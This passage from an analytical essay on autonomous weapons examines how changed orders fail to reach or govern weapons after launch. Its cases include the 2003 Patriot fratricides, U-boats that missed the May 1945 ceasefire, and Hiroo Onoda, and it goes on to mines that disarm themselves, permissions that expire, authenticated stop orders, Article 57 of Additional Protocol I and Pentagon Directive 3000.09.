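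A stricter weapons control status would not have saved the Tornado, because even a hold order lets a crew defend itself, and the screen showed a missile about to hit them. The missing codes are a clearer case of a machine whose settings did not match its orders. Loading them might not have helped, since a transponder without power may not answer any challenge. But the crew could not have told from an unanswered challenge whether the aircraft was hostile, its transponder was dead, or their own battery was not sending the right challenge.

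### The F-16, March 24

Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. The pilot believed that the radar had targeted the plane, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, and mistook the battery for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter.

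The board's public summary does not record how the battery classified the F-16, what mode the battery was in, whom its crew could contact, or what orders the crew and the pilot had. The incident is still relevant because the pilot had to judge from outside whether the battery was a threat. Handbooks on rules of engagement list targeting radar among the possible signs of hostile intent. A battery can still track aircraft while its launchers are on standby, and a pilot cannot see the launchers' status. An order that stops a weapon from firing may therefore not make it look any less dangerous to others nearby.

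### Launchers on standby

Hawley writes that Patriot units put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing. Hawley's earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), attributes the practice to some units. Neither account mentions a new written rule of engagement.

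Commanders wanted the computer to prepare an engagement and then request approval, but Patriot had no setting for this, so they improvised. Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none" one, with few points where an operator could influence it.

Meanwhile, crews were seeing tracks of missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), a television journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes in *Blue On Blue* how a Raytheon employee burst into its operations centre before the invasion and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Batteries in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but units in different countries had not shared such reports, according to the Army's information paper. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement in response. He describes the battalion as "weapons free", meaning that it could launch without higher approval. In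 doctrine, the term describes how certain a crew must be before firing, not who may authorize the shot. If soldiers used it as loosely as Riggs did, an order containing it could have had two meanings.

### The F/A-18, April 2

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

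A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to its battalion command centre, which marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" they were seeing the same hostile missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been nearly alone, while this crew had another battery's report to support its own. But the agreement was weak evidence, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and one fault could have caused both reports.

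The second battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with its launchers on standby. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery then fired two missiles, killing White.

Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The Washington Post's summary contradicts this, reporting that the centre ordered two missiles launched. But NBC News quotes Central Command's text, in which the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and the missiles then launched. The text adds that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process". Riggs's unnamed sources had already described an order to bring the launchers to operate status, which set off an automated launch. The accounts from Hawley, Central Command and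 Riggs agree closely enough to establish that the change of launcher status fired the missiles, without a separate order to shoot.

It is less certain whether the director wanted a launch at that moment. Central Command also wrote that the staff had to launch a countermissile quickly, which suggests they meant to shoot. Only Hawley states that the launch was unintended. Hawley studied the incident for the Army and had access to the people and documents, so this is probably right, but a director who expected a warhead within seconds might have given the same order hoping for a launch.

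The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Central Command thought the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor's seeker then found White's aircraft where the missile should have been. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody may ever know.

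Riggs's sources describe two cases in which Patriot crews did better. About 100 miles south, a Patriot screen also showed White's wingman as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had fired at White lost contact with its command centre, and its screen then showed fifteen missiles at once. The battery had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire.

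An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. As in Beirut, the restriction protected friends by leaving the troops exposed, though this time Iraq's missile force was nearly finished.

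### How a correct order produced the wrong state

"Bring your launchers to ready" was a reasonable order for someone who wanted only to prepare. The missile on the screen was not real, and Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status. But the launch itself followed from how two settings combined:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
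|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby as a precaution, the battery would not fire in either mode, so nothing in its behaviour reminded the director which mode it was in. The difference appeared only when the launchers became ready, with a target already on the screen.

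People giving orders usually specify one change and assume the rest. The director probably assumed that someone would still have to approve the shot. Soldiers fill such gaps for one another, sometimes wrongly, as the marines did in Compton when they heard "cover me". A machine combines the new setting with whatever settings it already has. The standby practice also meant that the same control readied the launchers and kept them from firing, so the crew could not prepare them without removing the only safeguard.

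The opposite failure, in which people misread correct data from a machine, had happened fifteen years earlier in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the *Stark* did not fire back. The Navy then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf to make clear that captains need not wait for the first shot. On July 3, 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an airliner climbing, but crew members reported a fighter diving at them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the case alongside the Patriot losses. The looser rules did not cause the misreading, but they allowed a captain who believed it to fire before the aircraft did anything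 hostile, and after the attack on the *Stark* every captain in the Gulf had a reason not to wait.

### Showing a commander the rules in force

A screen that read "automatic, standby" would have been accurate, but the tactical director would still have had to work out what it implied, with a missile apparently seconds away. A more useful display would show that the battery will fire at this target as soon as its launchers are ready. The best time to show it was days earlier, when the launchers first went to standby and there was time to ask whether automatic mode should stay on.

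The same display should show the number and time of the order behind the settings, how the system will treat unidentified aircraft, and which IFF codes are missing. This information has to come from the machine itself, because a crew that has forgotten a setting will report what it remembers. If the link to a battery fails, headquarters should see how old the last report is, so that nobody mistakes it for the current state. If headquarters has entered its order in machine-readable form, the system can also compare the order with the settings and warn of a mismatch. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for readable system status, but commanders equally need to know what the system will do. The system should require a human to separately confirm any setting that would cause an immediate launch.

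This would probably have helped in the F/A-18 case, but much less in the Tornado case, where the settings largely matched the orders and the criteria were too broad. More information can also go unused. Riggs reports that Patriot already had a page of data that would have shown whether the target near Karbala was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were launched before anyone could check it.

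Hawley objects more broadly that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who ordered the Army study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Every extra indicator gives the operator more to watch. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require. A confirmation button does not change this if the crew presses it by habit.

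### What has changed since

Patriot later gained the setting its commanders had lacked in 2003. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that a feature called Weapon Safe requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, which gives them a second look without the drawbacks of standby. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command centres and better software for identifying and classifying aircraft. These measures address the isolation and misclassification of 2003 fairly directly.

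Training has changed less. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened their training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

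Better equipment has not ended such losses elsewhere. On December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* recounts the incident from the Navy's investigation. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the downed jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. The ship had faced Houthi drones and cruise missiles earlier than its crew expected, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many faults, some systemic.

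Real targets are also far more common than they were in 2003. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that the Army command responsible for Patriot in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of fighting with Iran. Heavy attacks strengthen the case for automatic fire, but crews may also have to switch between automatic fire and human consent more often, and each switch is another chance for the settings to differ from the order.

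## Ceasefires that did not reach the weapon: mines, submarines and Hiroo Onoda

The Patriot battery near Karbala received its order, and the machine did more than the director probably intended. An order to stop can also fail because it never arrives, or because the recipient thinks it is a trick. Both happened at the end of the Second World War. A ceasefire is about the largest possible tightening of rules of engagement, since troops may be forbidden to attack enemy soldiers they could have attacked on sight a minute earlier.

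### When an armistice binds

The regulations annexed to *Laws and Customs of War on Land*, a convention signed at The Hague in 1907, require the parties to officially notify both the authorities concerned and the troops of an armistice "in good time". Fighting stops immediately after the notification or on a date the parties have fixed. The armistice of November 11, 1918 took effect at a fixed time, six hours after it was signed, which allowed time for the news to reach the trenches.

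If a ceasefire starts on notification, a weapon needs a working radio at that moment. A fixed start time requires only a clock, provided the weapon received the time beforehand. That time can rarely be programmed before deployment, because few wars end on a date known that early.

A serious violation by one side entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. If private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. The articles do not cover a uniformed unit that attacks because it was never told of the armistice. The side under attack has to guess whether the attack is a deliberate violation or the result of a communications failure, and a wrong guess could restart the war.

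### The order of May 4, 1945

Admiral Karl Dönitz became German head of state after Hitler's suicide. While negotiating a partial surrender to the British, he ordered every submarine at sea to stop fighting and return to base. Hoheisel-Huxmann's *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (2000) puts the first transmission at 4:14 p.m. German time on May 4, after which stations repeated the order at their scheduled times on all the necessary wavelengths. The order took effect at 8 a.m. the next day, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic*. Hoheisel-Huxmann found no published copy of the order's text, but inferred the same hour from the surrender terms. If that is right, the crews had almost 16 hours' notice.

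Until the general surrender took effect at 11:01 p.m. on May 8, Dönitz's order was the only thing that had changed for most U-boats. The earlier partial surrender in *The German Surrender Documents* (1945) covered only forces in the Netherlands, north-west Germany and Denmark, including naval ships in those areas. A U-boat that attacked a ship off Rhode Island on May 5 therefore disobeyed Dönitz but probably broke no armistice.

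Some crews received the order quickly. U-249, in the English Channel, picked it up at 1:28 a.m. on May 5, and U-2511, north of Scotland, apparently had it by about 3 a.m. Even for these boats, more than half of the notice period had already passed. U-2511's captain later said he then made a dummy attack on a British cruiser, coming within 600 metres and leaving without firing, but historians dispute whether the two ships could have met. Hoheisel-Huxmann also quotes the British naval historian Stephen Roskill, who counted 45 boats in the Atlantic, only eight of which obeyed at once. Many never received the message, and some ignored it.

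The snorkel, an air mast that let a U-boat run its diesel engines and charge its batteries underwater, had made reception harder. A boat could now stay down for weeks, hidden from Allied radar but also cut off from most radio. Even very long waves penetrate only about 15 metres of seawater. Germany's collapse had also damaged its means of sending the order. Its main transmitter for those waves stood at Kalbe, in Saxony-Anhalt, an area American troops had reached in April.

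### What U-853 could have received

U-853 left Norway on February 23, 1945 for the American coast. At 5:40 p.m. local time on May 5 it torpedoed the collier *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. By then, allowing for time zones, the ceasefire order had been in force for more than 15 hours. American warships hunted the submarine through the night and killed all 54 crew. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks it more likely that U-853 never got the order than that its captain, Helmut Frömsdorf, ignored it.

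Hamilton argues this in detail in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol*. No log survives, so he reconstructs the patrol from standing instructions. The boat would have used its snorkel for about an hour between midnight and 4 a.m., then lain on the bottom in about 39 metres of water. That would have given it perhaps one good opportunity to hear the order before the attack. U-boat headquarters had warned in November 1944 that long snorkel cruises damaged aerials.

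Hamilton reports that, after the attack, witnesses on a passing freighter saw U-853 surface and several men carry something yellow and inflatable onto the deck, then hurry below. The witnesses thought it was a raft. Hamilton is almost certain it was a balloon for lifting an aerial wire, and suggests that Frömsdorf had heard a garbled version of the order and wanted to confirm it. This is possible, but it rests on one sighting, and Frömsdorf might have wanted better reception for other reasons.

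Hamilton also points to U-530, which fired at ships near New York on May 4, 6 and 7 and missed. He treats this as another case of poor reception. But U-530 later sailed to Argentina instead of surrendering to the Allies at the end of the war, so its captain may not have wanted to obey. Poor reception is a better explanation for U-853 than for U-530, though neither case is certain.

### U-2336 and its sister

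Late on May 7, U-2336 torpedoed two merchant ships, *Avondale Park* and *Sneland I*, at the mouth of the Firth of Forth in Scotland. Nine men died, according to The Courier's *VE Day 75th anniversary U-boat attack led to pointless deaths off Fife*. By then German stations had been sending the ceasefire order for more than three days. The captain, Emil Klusmeier, said he had never received it. Scottish Shipwrecks' *Avondale Park* leaves open whether he was telling the truth or took what he knew was his last chance to sink a ship.

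Klusmeier had an obvious motive to lie, and three nights is a long time to hear nothing. The best evidence in his favour comes from U-2326, a boat of the same type in the same waters a day later. Its captain's report, translated in U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, describes a patrol that began at 1 a.m. on May 4, about 15 hours before the first transmission. He wrote that it was "almost impossible to receive anything", submerged or surfaced. On the morning of May 9, after the general surrender had taken effect, he was still approaching convoys. He held fire on one small escort only because it was too close.

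Just after midnight on May 10, U-2326 picked up a Norwegian station reporting that Germany had capitulated. Two hours later a large convoy passed. The captain was not sure the report was true, but he let the convoy go. He then moved towards open water and tried to get proper orders, which reached him in full on the night of May 11–12, a week after Dönitz had sent them. This shows that an honest captain in the same waters could have missed the order for even longer, but it does not prove that Klusmeier heard nothing, since two radios of the same type can perform differently.

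U-2336 attacked under outdated rules, and the British made the opposite mistake that night by relaxing before the new rules were in force. Scottish Shipwrecks reports that detection cables on the seabed registered the submarine on its way in, but that the operators ignored the signal because the Germans had already signed the surrender. The surrender would not take effect for about another day.

Other crews received two contradictory orders. Early on May 5, German commanders told the fleet to scuttle its submarines, then withdrew the order eight minutes later, according to Legion Magazine. Crews still destroyed 87 boats that day in the Baltic and along the North Sea coast. Some may have missed the second message, while others probably preferred the first because sinking their own boat seemed more honourable than handing it over.

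### The lieutenant on Lubang

Hiroo Onoda heard many times that the war was over, but for 29 years he did not believe it. In December 1944, the Japanese army sent Onoda, a 22-year-old intelligence officer, to Lubang, a small island south-west of Manila. His orders were to fight as a guerrilla and hold out, with no end date. His superiors forbade him to kill himself and promised to come back for him, even if it took years.

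American troops took the island early in 1945, and Onoda withdrew into the hills with three other soldiers. In October they found a leaflet saying that the war had ended on August 15. They had recently been shot at, and reasoned that this would not happen in peacetime. But islanders and police were shooting because the soldiers kept raiding and killing, so the group's own attacks produced the evidence it used to justify more of them.

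Later in 1945, aircraft dropped a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. Yamashita had the authority to issue it, but anyone with a printing press could have printed it. The men studied it and decided it was a forgery. In 1952, aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families. During a later search, one of Onoda's brothers called to him through a loudspeaker, and Onoda thought he was a skilled impersonator. These reasons come from Onoda's memoir, in which he had a great deal to justify, so they may be more coherent than what he thought at the time.

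One soldier left the group in 1949 and gave himself up the next year. Police or search parties killed the other two, in 1954 and 1972. The group killed about 30 islanders. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop only on the orders of a superior officer. The government traced Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, one of Onoda's wartime commanders, who had become a bookseller. On March 9 Taniguchi met Onoda on Lubang and read him an order to cease all military activity, and Onoda obeyed it.

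Onoda was less irrational than people usually make him out to be. How much a message should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is to appear if it is true than if it is false. Suppose Onoda thought that leaflets were certain to fall if the war was over, and equally certain to fall if the Americans wanted to trick him. Then finding one leaflet, or a hundred, should not have changed his mind. His mistake was to treat nearly all evidence this way, including photographs and voices that an enemy could hardly have obtained, and to take better evidence as proof of a cleverer enemy.

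The only proof Onoda would accept was an order from an officer he recognized. It is unclear when he settled on that condition, but he told nobody who could act on it until 1974, and the government then met it in less than three weeks. Before a mission, a unit and its headquarters should agree on what counts as a genuine order to stop, and on who can give it if the designated officer has died or left the military.

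### Mines and devices that disarm themselves

A naval contact mine cannot receive an order or judge whether one is genuine. Once armed, it explodes when a ship touches it, so it meets the literal definition of a very simple autonomous weapon. If it still works, it can sink a ferry years after a peace treaty. At the 1907 Hague conference, China reported that loose mines from the Russo-Japanese War had killed hundreds of its people after the war ended.

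Nobody could recall a mine, so Hague Convention VIII of 1907 required some mines to become harmless on their own. Unanchored contact mines must do so within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and anchored mines must do so as soon as they break loose from their moorings. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. This rule applied to the torpedoes that U-2326 fired and missed with in April 1945, but the captain's authority to fire more had no end date.

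The convention is weaker on anchored mines that stay in place. The states that lay them must "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, and must remove them after the war. An anchored mine can therefore remain dangerous through an armistice without anyone breaking a precise rule.

In 1996, Amended Protocol II to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons set numerical limits on how long some land mines may stay active. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, which soldiers cannot easily map or collect. At least 90 per cent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

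Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, but no more than 10 may still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up has to work on 99 of every 100 mines that failed to self-destruct. A battery that runs flat is a good back-up because the mine can't fire without power. The back-up would be much less useful if a single fault, such as a cracked casing, could disable the self-destruct mechanism and leave the firing circuit working.

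Mines that disarm themselves on a timer still cause problems after a ceasefire. If a truce begins on the timer's second day, the mine may stay live for another four weeks. A deactivated mine looks the same as a live one, so farmers have to stay out of the field until someone clears it. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers, for its member states.

### Permission that runs out

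A weapon usually keeps its authority to attack until someone cancels it, but a self-destructing mine loses that authority automatically. The same idea can work for a weapon with a radio. A human authorizes it to attack for a set period and can renew the period while the link works. If no renewal arrives, the authority ends. The main advantage of this expiring permission is that the weapon stops attacking when no message gets through, whereas U-853 remained free to attack in that situation.

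The difficulty is choosing the period. The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real system. Suppose radio outages last 20 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that many are short, a few are long, and an outage is no more likely to end soon because it has already lasted a while. Suppose also that the link renews the permission continuously until it fails. The chance that an outage outlasts a permission of *T* minutes is then

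$$P = e^{-T/20}$$

A 30-minute permission lapses in about 22 per cent of outages, and a 60-minute permission in about 5 per cent. But if commanders change the rules just after contact fails, the weapon may follow the old ones for up to 30 or 60 minutes. Each 14 minutes added to the permission halves the share of outages in which it lapses, but also lets the weapon follow outdated rules for up to 14 minutes longer. Each addition prevents fewer lapses than the last, so very long permissions are not worth the added risk.

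Small changes in the assumptions matter. If renewals arrive only every ten minutes, the weapon may have as little as 20 minutes left when the link fails, and the 30-minute permission lapses in about 29 per cent of outages instead of 22. The formula also assumes that outages are accidental, but an enemy who knows that the permission lasts an hour will jam the link for longer. In May 1945 the outage and the change of rules had the same cause, so losing contact should raise the weapon's estimate of the probability that something important has changed.

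The permission could also be limited to the length of notice given before a ceasefire. If commanders then issued no renewals extending past the agreed hour, every weapon that missed the announcement would have lost its permission by the time the ceasefire started. The U-boats had just under 16 hours' notice, but a boat that could listen only once a night would have needed a permission of at least 24 hours to keep fighting, so no single length would have met both requirements.

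They conflict even more for U-2326, whose crew received no orders for a week. Under a one-day permission, it would have been unable to attack for nearly its whole patrol. That would have been excellent in May 1945 but intolerable to German commanders in 1944, when their submarines had to stay silent to survive. Expiring permissions suit a drone that only occasionally loses contact. For a mission expected to be out of contact for weeks, commanders have to rely more on directives they write beforehand.

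Renewal also has to involve a decision. One officer who renews 30-minute permissions for 100 weapons must approve 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The officer will soon approve them by habit, and somebody will suggest automating them. Renewing permission for a whole group at once is more realistic, but only if the officer first has to check whether the mission and the area are still the same. The renewal then has to reach every weapon in the group. In Los Angeles, a renewal failed to reach some units.

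Only the authority to attack should lapse. A system that protects people may need to keep its authority to shoot down incoming missiles. Otherwise, an enemy could cut the link and leave them as exposed as the marines in Beirut. A mine has no such function and can shut down permanently. The designers of an armed aircraft need to decide in advance whether it returns, lands or circles when its permission ends. The timer should start when the human issues the permission. If it started when the message arrived, a delay would give the weapon extra time that nobody had granted.

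### Forged and blocked orders to stop

Onoda and the captain of U-2326 both had reason to suspect a trick. For much of the war, Britain ran radio stations that posed as German military broadcasters, including one aimed at U-boat crews. Anyone who can forge an order to stand down can disarm an enemy, and may be able to stop every weapon on the same network at once. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare calls it treacherous to broadcast a false report of an armistice. A forged technical command to a single drone is probably closer to an ordinary ruse, which the law of war permits, so the law offers limited protection against forged orders.

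An enemy can also gain by blocking a genuine order. If a commander tells a battery to stop firing because friendly aircraft are about to cross its area, an enemy who jams the order may get the aircraft shot down. During an armistice, a faction that wants the war to continue can block the other side's stand-down order, wait for one of that side's weapons to attack, and present the attack as a serious violation. The 1907 regulations would then give the faction's side an argument for resuming the fighting.

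An authenticated order carries proof of who sent it. A modern system would use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The weapon needs only the public key, so an enemy who captures the weapon still cannot sign orders. Wartime ciphers lacked this protection because someone who can read a shared cipher can usually write in it too, and the Allies could read much of the U-boats' traffic.

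A signature is not enough by itself, because an enemy could record a genuine order from last month and send it again. Before acting on an order to stop, the weapon should check four things:

1. The signature belongs to someone with authority over this weapon.
2. The serial number is higher than that of any order it has already accepted.
3. The order was issued recently, or names a future time at which it takes effect.
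4. The order covers this weapon and this area.

If the scuttling order and its cancellation had carried serial numbers, a machine that received the cancellation first would have discarded the older order when it arrived late. Most of the 87 crews could not raise their boats again, so an irreversible command should also require a delay or a second confirmation.

Expiry protects against recalls that never arrive, which authentication cannot do. When a permission will soon lapse anyway, an enemy gains less by blocking a recall and more by forging a renewal, so renewals need the same proof as recalls. An enemy can also disarm the weapon without forging anything, by jamming renewals until the permission lapses. Expiry therefore makes a weapon safer for bystanders but easier to neutralize. Changing the expiry period cannot remove this trade-off, though a protected radio link reduces it. Expiry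 also helps when a government collapses. Its officers may have destroyed their keys or fled, leaving no one with the authority to sign a recall, but the permissions still run out.

The remaining case is a message that seems plausible but carries no proof, such as the Norwegian broadcast. Onoda's policy was to ignore anything he could not verify. The captain of U-2326 held his fire, avoided contact and went looking for confirmation. His policy was better because letting one convoy pass in wartime would have been a much smaller mistake than killing people in peacetime. A machine could follow it by suspending attacks for a short, fixed time while it tries to reach a human, and keeping any authority it has for defence. The pause has to be limited, and repeated unsigned messages should not extend it, or an enemy could suspend the weapon's attacks indefinitely with easily made fakes.

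The other side must also be able to recognize that a weapon has stopped fighting. On May 12 U-2326 was heading for Kiel on the surface, flying a black flag beside its ensign as instructed, when a British bomber flew over and asked for its number. The crew gave it but could read only part of the aircraft's signals. The bomber circled and dropped a bomb. Over the next two days British forces directed the submarine to a Scottish loch, to Dundee, to Edinburgh and then back to Dundee. The crew patiently accepted these changes, but a machine with only one stored instruction for surrendering might not have been able to handle them.

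## What law and policy require when circumstances change after launch

The captain of the German submarine U-2326 let a convoy pass after hearing on the radio that Germany had capitulated, although he had no orders to stop. The modern law of war requires attackers to act on certain new information during an attack. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, they must call off or pause an attack once either of two facts becomes apparent: the target is no military objective, or the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

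The United States has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under the customary rule, attackers must do everything feasible to stop, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued with a summary that December) applies this and related rules to machines.

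Article 57 covers changes in the facts about a target, but not most changes in orders. If headquarters puts enemy radars off limits because it fears escalation, the radars are still military objectives, so attacking one would break the rules of engagement but not Article 57. The article also helps little when a mission turns from combat to policing. Under law-enforcement rules, the test is whether someone poses an imminent threat to life, even if the target was a military objective the day before.

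### Who has to notice

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom the new facts must become apparent. With a crewed aircraft, the obvious answer is the pilot. An autonomous weapon may have launched hours earlier and be out of radio contact, with only its own sensors observing the target.

If only a human's knowledge counts, a commander could avoid the duty to stop an attack by not looking. Counting the machine's data raises a different problem, because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. A camera may record children climbing into a truck, but the attack will continue unless a person sees the recording or a designer has programmed the software to stop in response.

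The ICRC deals with the first problem by extending the duty back to the choice of weapon. Attackers must gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. They can't excuse a missing precaution by saying their weapon made it impossible. If another available weapon would have let a person call off the strike, the law may require them to use it, and a commander who instead chose one that nobody can stop may already have broken the law at launch.

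This argument is weaker when no alternative would have kept a human in contact, for instance because the enemy is jamming every radio. The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off in time to have an effective way to destroy or neutralize themselves, and a back-up that deactivates them. It adds that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, there might be only a fraction of a second to cancel it. The ICRC argues that every attack begins when a human activates the weapon, much as several duties in the 1996 protocol on mines apply when the mines are laid. On that view, a munition that circles for an hour is attacking for the whole hour, and throughout that time someone has a duty to cancel the attack if circumstances require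 it.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC argues mainly that the law of war requires people to assess the specific context. Whether an object is a military objective depends on how the enemy is using it and on what destroying it would achieve at the time. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. That person must therefore judge every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if they tightly limit the weapon's area of operation, how long it is active and the kinds of target it can strike.

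Some targets stay lawful for longer than others. A tank, a military radar or a warship is a "military objective by nature", and will almost certainly still be one later the same day. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective only by use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of such a bus returning to civilian service before the weapon strikes it. Even after that change, the bus would still match the weapon's stored description.

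The same reasoning can apply to a change of orders. If negotiators are discussing a truce that would begin the next day, a commander who launches a weapon that will operate for two days can foresee that the permission to attack may end while the weapon is still active.

The main reply comes from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He thinks there is enough human judgment if the weapon's action is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack" (quoted in Deveraux 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph), and that requiring direct human control of every step would be impractical in combat. A 2018 American working paper gives a favourable example, in which a weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Because the whole complex is a military objective, using the weapon there resembles shelling it.

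The two sides use different language, but the ICRC also holds that people must make the legal assessment before activation, because by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. The sides disagree about how long that assessment remains valid and whether someone must be able to withdraw it. Artillery cannot be recalled either, but a shell may land within a minute. If a relevant change is equally likely at any moment, and unlikely in any given minute, the risk that the assessment becomes outdated before the strike is roughly 120 times higher for a weapon that searches for two hours than for a shell that lands in one minute.

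An American decision supports the ICRC's position. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that searched for its own targets. Work writes that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially as the search area or duration grew. Relying on judgment before launch can be enough for a short flight over an area without civilians, but is much less convincing for a long patrol over a town.

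### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and made minor changes in 2017 and 2023. The 2023 version was still current when Deveraux wrote in January 2026. Most of the directive concerns how to develop and approve a weapon, but several clauses are relevant if circumstances change after launch.

The most useful requirement is that a system complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Deveraux takes this to mean that a system that cannot get guidance must destroy itself or return to base, and notes that this is a burden where communications are poor.

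The clause works much like an expiring permission, but it protects only against a weapon that exceeds its limits. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for six hours, and the rules change after two. If the new order does not get through, nothing in the clause makes the weapon stop, because it is still within its time and area limits, and it operates for the remaining four hours under intentions the commander no longer has.

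The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with the system's status displayed and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features would help an operator who has a working link. As the Patriot case showed, a display can be accurate about the current state without making clear what the next command will do.

Systems must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Deveraux doubts that this will always be possible with machine learning and suggests relying more on audits afterwards. Such an audit could find that a weapon had applied outdated rules, which might save people in later operations, but it would come too late to prevent harm in the operation it examined.

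One clause requires the people who use these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and "applicable rules of engagement". It does not specify whether the applicable rules are those in force when the weapon is activated or when it strikes. If the rules at activation apply, an operator who activated the weapon under valid rules may have complied even if it fires an hour after those rules changed. Applying the rules at the time of the strike protects the target better, but it makes the operator responsible even if nobody could have communicated the change.

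The directive's definition of an unintended engagement has a similar gap. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If a radar is removed from the target list an hour after launch and the weapon then hits it, the commander did intend the strike at launch, so the definition may not cover it. Designers and investigators would have an easier job if the Pentagon stated that intent is judged at the time of the strike, and that any strike under withdrawn rules is a reportable failure.

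Finally, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in this short document. Such vague wording is useful in a policy that has to cover both missile defence and drones that search for targets, but a captain can't tell from it whether a six-hour search is too long.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

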